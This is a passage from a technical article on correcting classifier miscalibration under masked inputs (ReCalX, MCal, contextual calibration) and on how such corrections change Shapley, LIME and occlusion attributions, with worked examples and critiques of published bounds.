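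Decker and colleagues also extend the idea to regression, where the model predicts a number along with a probability distribution around it. Temperature scaling doesn't apply there, but other order-preserving corrections do. In tests on two tabular datasets, such a correction lowered the calibration error under masking.

### Effect on calibration error

Decker and colleagues compared three versions of each classifier: uncorrected, corrected with one ordinary temperature fitted on clean inputs, and corrected with ReCalX. They estimated every calibration error on at least 5,000 new examples. The table shows the largest error over all mask levels for some of their sixteen combinations of classifier and data. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network, SigLIP classifies photographs by matching them to text descriptions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the simplest type of neural network. In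 the tabular rows, "ResNet" means a version of that design adapted to tables.

| Classifier and data | Stand-in | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | black | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | black | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT, ImageNet | black | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet | black | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ViT, ImageNet | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
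| MLP, Pol | column mean | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.168 |
| ResNet, Pol | column mean | 0.863 | 1.017 | 0.091 |
| ResNet, Electricity | column mean | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| MLP, Credit | column mean | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| ResNet, Credit | column mean | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

In the earlier example of a two-class classifier that is right 80% of the time, the vision transformer's uncorrected error of 0.262 would correspond to a confidence of about 97.5%. An error of 0.306, as after ordinary temperature scaling, would correspond to 98%, and an error of 0.008, as after ReCalX, to 85%.

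These results are strong evidence against calibrating only on clean inputs. The ordinary temperature, fitted that way, increased the largest error in nine of the sixteen combinations, including seven of the eight on tabular data. It tripled the largest error for the tabular ResNet on Electricity, although that error was very small to begin with. It reduced the error for the two convolutional image networks and SigLIP, but ReCalX reduced it far more. ReCalX had the lowest error in all sixteen combinations and cut the uncorrected maximum by more than half in fifteen.

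The exception is the tabular ResNet on the Credit dataset, where the maximum fell by only 6.9%, from 0.083 to 0.077. The average over mask levels fell from 0.072 to 0.037, so the correction worked at some levels but did almost nothing at the worst one. Decker and colleagues don't discuss the reason, but the classifier may have been overconfident when it predicted one class and underconfident when it predicted another. A temperature moves the confidence of both in the same direction, so the best compromise may be close to no change.

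More bins improve the result, with little gain beyond ten, and a few hundred validation examples are enough for most of the possible improvement. The exact figures are less certain than three decimals suggest. In the workshop version, Decker and colleagues reported a maximum of 0.013 for the vision transformer after ReCalX and 0.014 for the DenseNet. They later reported 0.008 and 0.010, also with black pixels and 200 validation images. Estimating this error for 1,000 classes is hard, and their estimator is unbiased only in the limit of large samples. Still, an uncertainty of about 0.005 is small compared with the drop from 0.262.

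#### Errors within a mask level

Two masks can cover the same share of a photograph but affect the classifier very differently, for example when one covers the dog's head and the other covers grass. ReCalX gives both the same temperature. Taking the maximum calibration error over mask levels can miss this difference, because the error at each level pools all the random masks.

Suppose the classifier in the worked example makes all its predictions at 99% confidence. Half of the masks leave the head visible, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on those. The other half cover the head, and it is right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the fitted temperature is still 3.3 and the confidence of every prediction becomes 80%.

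| | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Masks that leave the head visible (95% right) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Masks that cover the head (65% right) | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Both pooled (80% right) | 0.43 | 0 |

The pooled error is now zero, but neither kind of mask is calibrated, and the error for masks that leave the head visible is larger than before. Fitting by cross-entropy minimises the average error over the masks in a bin, so it can increase the error for some of them. The correction is still worthwhile in this example because the largest error falls from 0.97 to 0.09. Real classifiers also tend to be less confident when the important part is missing, and temperature scaling preserves such differences.

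The pattern of the mask also matters, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found with scattered black patches. A temperature fitted on scattered patches could therefore be wrong for a tool that masks connected superpixels, even at the same mask level. The safest course is to fit the temperature on masks drawn the same way the explanation tool will draw them.

### A guarantee for single explanations

The formula for predictive power concerns averages over a dataset. For the explanation of a single prediction, Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attribution for input $x$, and $\phi^*(x)$ the attribution the tool would have produced if the classifier had been perfectly calibrated under every mask. Let $CE^{\max}$ be the largest calibration error of any single feature set. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

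$$\frac1d\,\|\phi(x)-\phi^*(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;2\,CE^{\max}+\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

The left-hand side is the squared difference between the two scores for a feature, averaged over the $d$ features. The theorem covers tools that compute their scores as weighted sums of outputs, such as Shapley values and LIME.

The bound barely constrains Shapley values. At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), its second term is $\sqrt{8\ln 20}\approx 4.9$. A Shapley value of a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 2, so the mean squared difference can't exceed 4. The inequality therefore holds for any two Shapley attributions, however bad the calibration. The second term falls below 4 only when the confidence is below about 86%, and even at 50% it is 2.4. No correction can reduce this term, because it doesn't depend on the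 calibration error.

The first term is sound and gives a useful bound on the average over inputs. For one mask and one input, $u$ is the difference between the classifier's probability for a class and the calibrated probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence, limits $u^2$ to at most half the divergence between the two distributions. So the average of $u^2$ over inputs is at most half the calibration error for that mask.

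A Shapley value is an average of differences between the outputs for two masks, so its error is an average of differences $u-w$ between two such gaps. Because $(u-w)^2\le 2u^2+2w^2$, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, the halves add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1d\,\|\phi(X)-\phi^*(X)\|_2^2\Big]\;\le\;2\,CE^{\max}$$

The same argument works for occlusion, which uses only one such difference per feature.

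The problem is the step from this average to a statement about one input. The term $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$ is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4. That inequality limits how far the mean of many independent draws can stray from its expected value, and it is of little use for only one draw.

Markov's inequality gives a more useful limit here. A nonnegative quantity can exceed 20 times its average in at most 5% of cases, so with 95% confidence the mean squared difference is at most $40\,CE^{\max}$. If the vision transformer's figure of 0.008 after ReCalX held for every feature set, the limit would be about 0.31, which is low enough to be informative. With the uncorrected 0.262, it would be 10.5, again too large to rule anything out. The actual limit after ReCalX would be somewhat higher than 0.31, because 0.008 is the maximum over mask levels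 and the largest error for a single feature set is probably greater.

Even the bound on the average is loose for images. With $CE^{\max}=0.008$, it allows a typical difference of $\sqrt{0.016}\approx 0.13$ per feature. The Shapley values of 196 patches add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.005, and a difference of 0.13 per patch could make the two explanations unrecognisably different. The bound is rather more informative for a table with five columns, where the average Shapley value can be as high as 0.2.

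An upper bound can show that good calibration under all masks keeps an explanation close to the calibrated one, but not that poor calibration does any damage, since two attributions may agree even when the bound allows them to differ. The formula for predictive power is the better theoretical argument for ReCalX because it is an equality in which each unit of calibration error at a given mask lowers the predictive power of the visible features by exactly one unit.

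## Correcting the predicted class with a linear map on the outputs

Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it can lower a classifier's confidence in a wrong class but can't put the right one first. If a brain-scan model predicts "healthy" for a masked scan of a tumour, temperature scaling might lower its confidence from 90% to 51%, but the prediction would still be "healthy". The missingness-bias score depends only on which class is ranked first, so temperature scaling can't change it.

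Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Any other linear correction changes the prediction for some possible logits, and those predictions may have been correct. MCal uses a more general linear correction despite this risk because it can undo class skew.

### The MCal algorithm

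MCal replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, where $W$ is a matrix with one row and one column per class and $b$ holds one offset per class. The corrected logit for class $k$ is $\sum_j W_{kj}z_j+b_k$, so every original logit can contribute to every corrected one. Guo and colleagues had introduced this formula as matrix scaling, which they fitted to true labels on clean inputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit it to masked inputs and use a different target:

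1. Run the classifier on a set of clean inputs and record the predicted class $c_i$ for each one.
2. Mask each input at random, run the classifier again and record the logits $z_i$.
3. Find the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the average cross-entropy between the corrected output for the masked input and the clean prediction:

$$L(W,b)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log \tilde p_{c_i}(i),\qquad \tilde p(i)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wz_i+b)$$

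4. Let the explanation tool query the wrapped model, which applies $W$ and $b$ to the logits before the softmax.

Step 3 is an ordinary multinomial logistic regression, the standard statistical model for predicting a category (here, the clean prediction) from several numbers (the masked logits). It uses no true labels, so a hospital could fit MCal on scans that no doctor has annotated. Sridhar and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, and each fit took five seconds or less.

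The meaning of the corrected probabilities depends on the target. ReCalX estimates the probability that a class is the true one, whereas MCal estimates the probability that the classifier would predict that class from the whole input, given its logits for the masked input. If the classifier mistakes one type of tumour for healthy tissue even on unmasked scans, MCal learns to reproduce the mistake.

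### A worked example

Sridhar and colleagues illustrate MCal with a masked scan for which the classifier gives 70% to "healthy" and 30% to "tumor". The correction changes these to 40% and 60%. The odds of "tumor" rise from 3/7 to 3/2, a factor of 3.5, so adding $\ln 3.5\approx1.25$ to the "tumor" logit is enough to make this correction.

An example with invented outputs shows where such an offset comes from. The classifier gives "tumor" a probability of 30% for 75 of 100 masked scans and 10% for the other 25.

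| Masked output for "tumor" | Scans | Clean prediction "tumor" | Clean prediction "healthy" | Corrected output for "tumor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 10% | 25 | 7 | 18 | 28% |

In the best fit, $W$ is the identity matrix, so the correction only adds 1.25 to the "tumor" logit. The corrected output in each row then equals the share of scans whose clean prediction is "tumor" (45/75 = 60% and 7/25 = 28%).

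Before the correction, the classifier predicts "healthy" for all 100 masked scans and agrees with its clean prediction on 48 of them. Afterwards, it predicts "tumor" for 75 and agrees on 63. The correction changes 45 wrong "healthy" predictions back to "tumor", but it also flips 30 that were right. All 75 scans have the same masked logits, so no function of those logits could separate the 45 from the 30.

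### What fitting the offsets guarantees

The derivative of the loss with respect to the offset for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde p_k(i)-\frac{n_k}{n}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of fitting examples with clean prediction $k$. At a minimum this derivative is zero. The average corrected probability of each class therefore equals the share of clean inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. In the example, the average is $(75\times0.60+25\times0.28)/100=0.52$, and 52 of the 100 clean predictions are "tumor".

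The guarantee holds on the fitting data, as long as the fit reaches a minimum and has no penalty on the offsets. It covers the probabilities but not how often each class is the most probable. In the example, "tumor" is the most probable class for 75 masked scans but only 52 clean ones. Some missingness bias remains, at 0.11, down from 0.73.

In the extreme case of full masking, where every feature is replaced with a fixed value, the best corrected output is always the class frequencies of the clean predictions. The predicted class is then always the most common one, so the missingness bias stays high, as it did for the ideal predictor in the section on distortion.

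MCal thus doesn't directly minimise the score that Sridhar and colleagues use to evaluate it. They explain that the score depends only on the top class and isn't differentiable, so gradient methods can't optimise it. Cross-entropy seems the better objective anyway, because it also penalises errors that cancel out in the class totals. For example, if masking made a classifier swap dogs and cats, a matrix that exchanges the two logits would restore every prediction.

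### The convergence theorem

Sridhar and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, because the cross-entropy of a softmax is convex in the logits and the corrected logits are linear in $W$ and $b$. As with ReCalX's temperatures, a gradient method therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

They then say the optimisation always converges to the same optimal solution. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, because a convex function can have many minimisers or none.

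Some of the non-uniqueness is harmless. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of $W$ leaves the outputs unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Non-uniqueness caused by a shortage of data is more serious. With 1,000 classes and 500 fitting examples, many different matrices produce identical outputs on those examples but different outputs on new ones, so the fitted matrix depends on where the optimiser started.

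A minimiser can also fail to exist. With nothing masked, the target is simply the class with the largest logit, which the uncorrected classifier already ranks first. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 keeps that class first and makes the loss smaller. For the toy dog photograph, with logits of 2.2 and 0, the numbers are:

| Logits multiplied by | Confidence in "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
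| 1 | 90% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.012 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

As the multiplier grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Mattei and Loureiro prove the equivalent result for temperature scaling. If a classifier makes no errors on the fitting data, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so the best temperature is effectively zero. They treat this as an unusual case that mostly arises when the fitting set is too small. With MCal, it always happens when nothing is masked, because the classifier's own predictions are the target.

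The problem arises in practice because Sridhar and colleagues also fit a corrector (a pair of $W$ and $b$) for a mask level of 0. How much the corrector's confidence rises depends on when the optimiser stops. At their learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move each entry of $W$ by roughly 5 over 5,000 steps. If $W$ starts as the identity matrix, this is enough to raise the toy classifier's confidence from 90% to more than 99.99%.

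The clean logits completely determine the clean prediction, so near-certainty is correct as an estimate of that prediction, but it overstates the chance that the prediction matches the true label. A classifier that was right 90% of the time at 90% confidence on clean inputs is still right 90% of the time after the correction, but its confidence is now almost 100%.

Several changes could prevent this. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any increase in confidence or adding a small penalty to the loss. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) smooth the targets when they fit a temperature, so that no class has a target probability of 1. MCal could also use all the clean probabilities as the target instead of only the top class. The identity matrix and zero offsets would then be optimal when nothing is masked. The loss would still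 be convex, and the method would still need no labels.

### One corrector or one per mask level

Sridhar and colleagues tested two versions of MCal. The simpler one fits a single corrector to inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being masked. The other fits a separate corrector for each mask level and applies the one whose level is closest to the input's. They used 16 levels for images, from 0 to 15/16, and ten for text and tables, from 0 to 9/10.

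The separate correctors gave a lower missingness bias, which makes sense given the single corrector's training data. When each of the 16 patches has a 50% chance of being masked, about 98% of the masks cover between 4 and 12 patches, so the single corrector is trained on very few inputs at the low mask levels that occlusion uses or at either extreme, which KernelSHAP weights most heavily. Its guarantee about average probabilities also holds only for all the masks together, so it can predict "tumor" too often at some levels and too rarely at others, as long as the errors balance.

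Even the separate correctors don't include one for full masking. A fully masked scan has to use the corrector for 15/16 masking, which Sridhar and colleagues fitted to scans with one sixteenth still visible. A corrector for full masking would be easy to add.

### Parameters and overfitting

The number of parameters in $W$ grows with the square of the number of classes. Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced together with matrix scaling, avoids this by restricting $W$ to a diagonal matrix, so each class has its own multiplier and offset.

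| Correction | Parameters for $K$ classes | 4 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 8 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, MCal | $K^2+K$ | 20 | 1,001,000 |

Using a separate corrector for each of 16 mask levels multiplies these parameter counts by 16. The brain scans, with four classes, then need 320 parameters. ImageNet would need about 16 million, not far below the 22 million in the small vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested.

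A full matrix can overfit badly on clean images. Guo and colleagues fitted one with 10,100 parameters to 5,000 photographs in 100 classes. It raised the expected calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 25.5%, while a single temperature lowered it to 1.3%. With 10 classes, a matrix cut the error from 4.6% to 1.0%. On ImageNet, the fit failed to converge.

Sridhar and colleagues also find that when MCal is fitted on few examples, the training loss keeps falling while accuracy on new inputs hardly improves. Producing more masked copies of each input helps only up to a point, because all copies of an input share a single clean prediction. Sridhar and colleagues recommend penalizing large parameters or using a diagonal matrix.

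Berta and colleagues refine the penalty. They first apply a temperature, then penalise the offsets, the matrix's diagonal and its other entries separately, with weaker penalties when there is more data. On the 100-class photographs, an unpenalised matrix increased the cross-entropy of the 110-layer ResNet by 35, while their version reduced it by 0.61. A temperature alone reduced it by 0.60, so the extra parameters added almost nothing there. Those parameters might matter more for masked inputs, where the errors differ more between classes, but Berta and colleagues tested only ordinary calibration against true labels.

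A diagonal matrix is probably the sensible default for hundreds of classes. Its offsets can lower the logits of classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which a black-patched ResNet predicts too often. But it can't use the "crossword" logit as evidence about another class, so it corrects less than a full matrix could with enough data.

### Access to logits and effect on accuracy

MCal needs the scores for all classes on both clean and masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues list this as a limitation because some commercial language models don't return all the scores. If a service returns probabilities, their logarithms can replace the logits. The result is identical for temperature scaling. With a full matrix it can differ somewhat, but the fit is still a logistic regression with the same guarantees. A service that returns only the name of the predicted class doesn't provide enough information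 for either version.

MCal can change predictions, so it can also change accuracy. On an artificial dataset with three classes, Sridhar and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on masked inputs from 59% to 93%. This result shows that a linear map can undo a large skew, but not how often real classifiers have a skew this simple.

Sridhar and colleagues also measured accuracy on brain scans, medical exam questions and a table of patient data. They write in the main text that both versions of MCal improved accuracy at every mask level, including 0, but in the caption for the same results they call the accuracy comparable. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that wrong predictions on clean inputs can mislead MCal and sometimes lower accuracy.

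The more cautious description is more plausible for clean inputs. At level 0, a perfectly fitted corrector reproduces the classifier's own predictions, so accuracy doesn't change. A corrector could raise accuracy only if it deviated from those predictions in ways that happened to match the true labels.

Gains at higher masking levels are easier to explain, since the clean predictions are mostly right and masking often makes them wrong. But where the classes are unequal, part of the gain may come from predicting the most common class more often. For example, if two classes are split 60/40 and the classifier assigns every fully masked image to the smaller class, switching to the larger class would raise accuracy from 40% to 60% without using any evidence from the image.

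### Contextual calibration and its successors

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had already applied a correction of the same form to a similar problem in language models. It tested GPT-3, an early large language model, as a classifier. Each prompt contained a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to label. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in its training data. With one set of four examples, changing only their order moved accuracy from 54% to 93%.

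Their solution, contextual calibration, first replaces the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but for one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the content-free text. A review now needs more than 61.8% to count as "Positive", instead of 50%. This improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

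In MCal's notation, contextual calibration uses a diagonal $W$ and sets $b$ to zero, but it acts on probabilities because OpenAI's interface didn't provide logits. Dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm, so contextual calibration predicts the same label as a map on log-probabilities with $W$ fixed at the identity and a set of offsets as $b$. It needs no training data because the offsets come from the empty input, which plays the same role as an all-black photograph.

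Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in a sense they compare to zeroing a set of scales, rather than to mean matching confidence to accuracy. MCal is also calibration in the zeroing sense.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes the empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample from a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model favours "entailment", probably because the two texts match. An offset based on this input would add a bias, so *Batch Calibration* estimates the offsets from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. MCal avoids the problem in a similar way, by fitting to many partly masked inputs whose clean predictions are available.

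In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that contextual calibration and several of its successors all reduce to adding offsets to the logits. Offsets move the boundary between two labels but can't reverse a model's tendency to rank them the wrong way round. Their method, which is close to vector scaling, fits a multiplier and an offset for each class by logistic regression, using the labelled examples in the prompt.

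In tests with three language models on nine datasets, it beat *Batch Calibration* by an average of 7.1 points on the F1 score, a measure of classification quality. On film reviews with five grades, one model's accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, while the offset-only methods reached 25%. The fit had given one class a negative multiplier, which reversed the model's ranking of two neighbouring grades. MCal's matrix can also reverse a classifier's ranking of classes when masking has inverted it.

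There is also some direct evidence that an unwanted change to the input can act on the outputs almost linearly. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage in the prompt. They measured how the passage changed the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". For one model and benchmark, the gap with the passage was about 0.55 times the gap without it, minus 1.05, and this line explained 90% of the variation. Across two models and four benchmarks, linear fits explained between 74% and 90%.

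With those numbers, a "yes" stays "yes" after the irrelevant passage is added only if its original confidence was above about 87%, because the original gap must exceed $1.05/0.55\approx1.9$. Reversing the line would restore most of the lost answers. Masking is harder to correct because a mask also removes evidence, whereas an irrelevant passage leaves the whole picture visible.

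## How a change in the outputs changes the attributions

Since an explanation tool treats a corrected classifier exactly like the original, any change in the scores comes from the change in the outputs. For occlusion, Shapley values and LIME, this effect can be calculated, because all three compute their scores as weighted sums of the masked outputs. The calculation uses two properties:

- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of two parts, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the parts. Multiplying the output by a number multiplies every score by that number.
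- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, they get the same score.

Occlusion and Shapley values have both properties, and LIME has them under some conditions. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME for images is linear when it uses many samples and no penalty on the size of the coefficients. They also note that its sample weights depend only on how many superpixels are masked, which makes it symmetric. The standard software includes a small penalty, but they consider it negligible for the default 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels. LIME's original option of keeping only $K$ features breaks linearity, so the results below don't apply to that option.

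Except where a source is named, these results are consequences of linearity and symmetry, not published findings about ReCalX or MCal.

### Logits and probabilities

Both corrections act on logits, but Decker and colleagues define attributions as weighted sums of probabilities. Covert and colleagues treat the choice of which output to explain as independent of how a tool masks features and how it summarises the results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that many methods leave this choice unclear, and that some methods performed better on logits and others on probabilities.

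For two classes, the margin $m$ is the logit of the class under study minus the logit of the other class, and the probability of the class under study is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 raises this probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. The attributions are linear in whichever output the tool receives, but a correction that is simple on the margin is usually not simple on the probability.

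The margin and the probability can have different explanations even without any correction. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed this for a model whose margin is a constant plus the sum of two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their mean and the constant is positive, both Shapley values are zero for the margin but positive for the probability. With a constant of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas give about 0.07 and 0.02 for the probability. These values are positive because the formulas average the output over the possible values of a hidden feature, and the probability curve flattens out, which lowers the average. Replacing a hidden feature with its mean instead would give zero for both outputs. Kumar and Chandran also found cases where the most important feature differs between the two outputs.

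Explaining a single logit has a further problem, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes that logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on an image classifier by adding a quantity computed from the top-left corner of the image to every logit. The predictions stayed the same, but heatmaps based on a single logit highlighted that corner. Their test used gradients, but masking the corner would also change the logit. Margins don't have this problem, because the added quantity cancels.

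### An offset that depends on the number of masked features

Suppose masking changes the margin by an amount $g$ that depends only on how many features remain visible. The tool then receives $v(S)+g(|S|)$ in place of the unbiased margin $v(S)$. By linearity, each feature's score is its score for $v$ plus its score for $g$. All features are interchangeable in $g$, so by symmetry they all get the same extra amount:

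| Tool | Amount added to every feature's score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | $\big(g(d)-g(0)\big)/d$ |
| Occlusion | $g(d)-g(d-1)$ |
| LIME | the slope of a weighted straight-line fit of $g$ against the number of visible features |

For example, suppose the true effects of features A, B and C on the margin are 3, 1 and 0, and masking any feature lowers the margin by a further 2. All three tools then give scores of 5, 3 and 2. A correction that adds 2 back for each masked feature restores 3, 1 and 0. The features are ranked correctly even without the correction, but C then appears to be evidence for the class although it has no effect.

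If a brain-scan classifier drifted towards "healthy" as more patches were masked, regardless of which ones, every patch would look like evidence for a tumour. MCal can correct this drift if it has a separate offset for each mask level. The offsets would subtract the same amount from each patch's attribution.

A constant can still change the conclusions people draw from the scores. A feature with a true effect of −1 would score +1 in the example, so evidence against the class would look like evidence for it. A ranking by absolute size can also reverse, as when effects of 1 and −1.5 become 3 and 0.5.

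#### The same offset on the probability scale

The softmax turns this constant into a different amount for each feature. If the margin is 2 when all three features are visible, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | Margin, uncorrected | Margin, corrected | Probability, uncorrected | Probability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

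The correction now raises A's score and lowers the other two. Without it, the margin is so low on heavily masked inputs that revealing A alone raises the probability only to 5%. Still without the correction, most of the increase comes when the last feature is revealed, and the Shapley calculation credits that feature, whichever it is. With the correction, A has its full effect regardless of the order in which the features are revealed.

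With three or more classes, the correction can also change the order. Suppose a classifier chooses between "dog", "cat" and "maze", and masking either the head or the grass gives "dog" these leads over the other two:

| Masked patch | Lead over "cat" | Lead over "maze" | Probability of "dog" | Probability after adding 3 to the lead over "maze" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 1 | 51% | 62% |
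| Grass | 3 | 0 | 49% | 91% |

Before the correction, occlusion ranks the grass slightly above the head, because masking the grass produces the lower probability. After the correction, it ranks the head clearly above the grass. The ranking changes even though the offset is the same for both inputs, because removing the spurious "maze" evidence leaves "cat" as the main alternative to "dog", and the head distinguishes the two.

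#### Correcting only the fully masked input

Changing only the fully masked output adds exactly the same constant to every Shapley value, on either scale and with any number of classes. The toy classifier from the first section gave a black picture a 0.10 probability of "dog". Raising this to 0.50 lowers each of the three Shapley values by $0.40/3\approx0.13$, from 0.53, 0.23 and 0.03 to 0.40, 0.10 and −0.10.

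The grass now counts against "dog" because the picture with only the grass visible still has its old output of 0.10, well below the corrected output for the black picture. With 196 patches, the same change would lower each score by only 0.002. Occlusion scores wouldn't change, since occlusion never masks the whole picture when there is more than one feature.

### Temperatures that vary with the mask level

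The effect of ReCalX is easiest to see in the difference between two features' scores. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give a formula for this difference. They use Shapley values to price training examples, but the algebra is the same for input features:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the output with feature $i$ added minus the output with feature $j$ added, averaged over every set of $k-1$ features that contains neither. Both inputs in each comparison have $k$ visible features. In the toy photograph, showing the head instead of the body raises the output by $0.70-0.40=0.30$ when one patch is visible and by $0.80-0.50=0.30$ when two are. The average is 0.30, which matches the gap between their Shapley values of 0.53 and 0.23.

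A temperature that depends only on the mask level divides both margins in a comparison by the same number. Each $\Delta_k$ therefore becomes $\Delta_k/T_k$, which changes how much each size counts. With three features, this can be enough to reverse an order:

| Features visible | A's lead over B in the margin | Temperature | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
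| Average (difference in Shapley values) | 0.25 | | −0.25 |

The correction turns A's 0.25 lead over B into a 0.25 lead for B. If the classifier's overconfidence grows with masking, the fitted temperatures also grow, so comparisons between heavily masked inputs have less influence on the attributions.

Positive temperatures can't reverse the order when A's average lead is positive at every size, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. A single temperature for all mask levels can't reverse the order in any case, since it divides every score for the margin by the same number.

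#### Which tools are most affected

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) extends the formula to all semivalues, which are scores that average a feature's effects with weights that depend only on the size of the set. Occlusion is a semivalue that compares features only at size $d-1$, so all its comparisons use the same temperature and ReCalX can't change the order of occlusion scores for a margin.

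A formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for LIME's coefficients leads to a similar result. The difference between two coefficients is a weighted average of the leads at equal sizes. But image LIME keeps each superpixel with a probability of 1/2, so with 100 superpixels about 96% of its masks have levels between 0.4 and 0.6. With ten equal bins, that range would have only two main temperatures, and the order could change much only if those two differed a lot. Shapley values give every size the same weight, from nearly empty to nearly complete, so differences between temperatures can affect their ranking the most.

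Level-dependent temperatures can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the classifier ignores. If the margin is 6 with or without a patch, the patch's occlusion score is 0. With a temperature of 1 for the clean input and 1.5 for the masked one, the corrected margins are 6 and 4, and the score becomes 2. In a large image this won't happen with occlusion, because the clean input and an input with one masked patch both fall in ReCalX's first bin. But in a table with five columns, masking one column hides a fifth of the features, so the two inputs use different temperatures.

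#### Temperatures and probabilities

When the tool explains probabilities, even a single temperature can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose the margin is 0 with only feature A visible and −1 with only feature B visible, and that making feature C visible as well raises these margins to 4 and 6.

| Output explained | A's lead, 1 feature visible | A's lead, 2 features visible | Difference in Shapley values |
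|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Probability | 0.231 | −0.016 | 0.11 |
| Probability at $T=4$ | 0.062 | −0.087 | −0.01 |

B ranks above A on the margin, but A ranks above B on the probability because the probability curve is nearly flat between margins of 4 and 6. A temperature of 4 reduces those margins to 1 and 1.5, where the curve is steeper, and B ranks above A again. At high temperatures, the two-class probability is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{m}{4T}$, which is linear in the margin $m$. A single high temperature therefore makes an explanation of probabilities resemble an explanation of margins.

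This kind of change has been observed in rankings of training examples. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that order-preserving changes to the measure of model performance moved many examples up or down the ranking.

A stronger condition does preserve the order on probabilities. If there are two classes and A leads B in every comparison, no set of temperatures can put B ahead, because a higher margin always means a higher probability at the same temperature. With more classes, A's input must also have the higher margin against every other class. The dog example fails this condition because "dog" has the larger lead over "maze" with the head masked, but the larger lead over "cat" with the grass masked. Dividing the original logits by 4 lowers the probability of "dog" from 51% to 38% with the head masked and from 49% to 40% with the grass masked, so the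 temperature alone reverses the occlusion ranking.

### One matrix for all mask levels

The simpler version of MCal applies the same $W$ and $b$ to every input. By linearity, feature $i$'s score for the corrected logit $\tilde z_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\phi_i(\tilde z_k)=\sum_j W_{kj}\,\phi_i(z_j)$$

The scores for the corrected logit are therefore a weighted sum of the original scores for all the classes. The offset $b_k$ does not affect the scores because it is the same for every mask. It cancels in occlusion and Shapley values, and LIME's intercept absorbs it.

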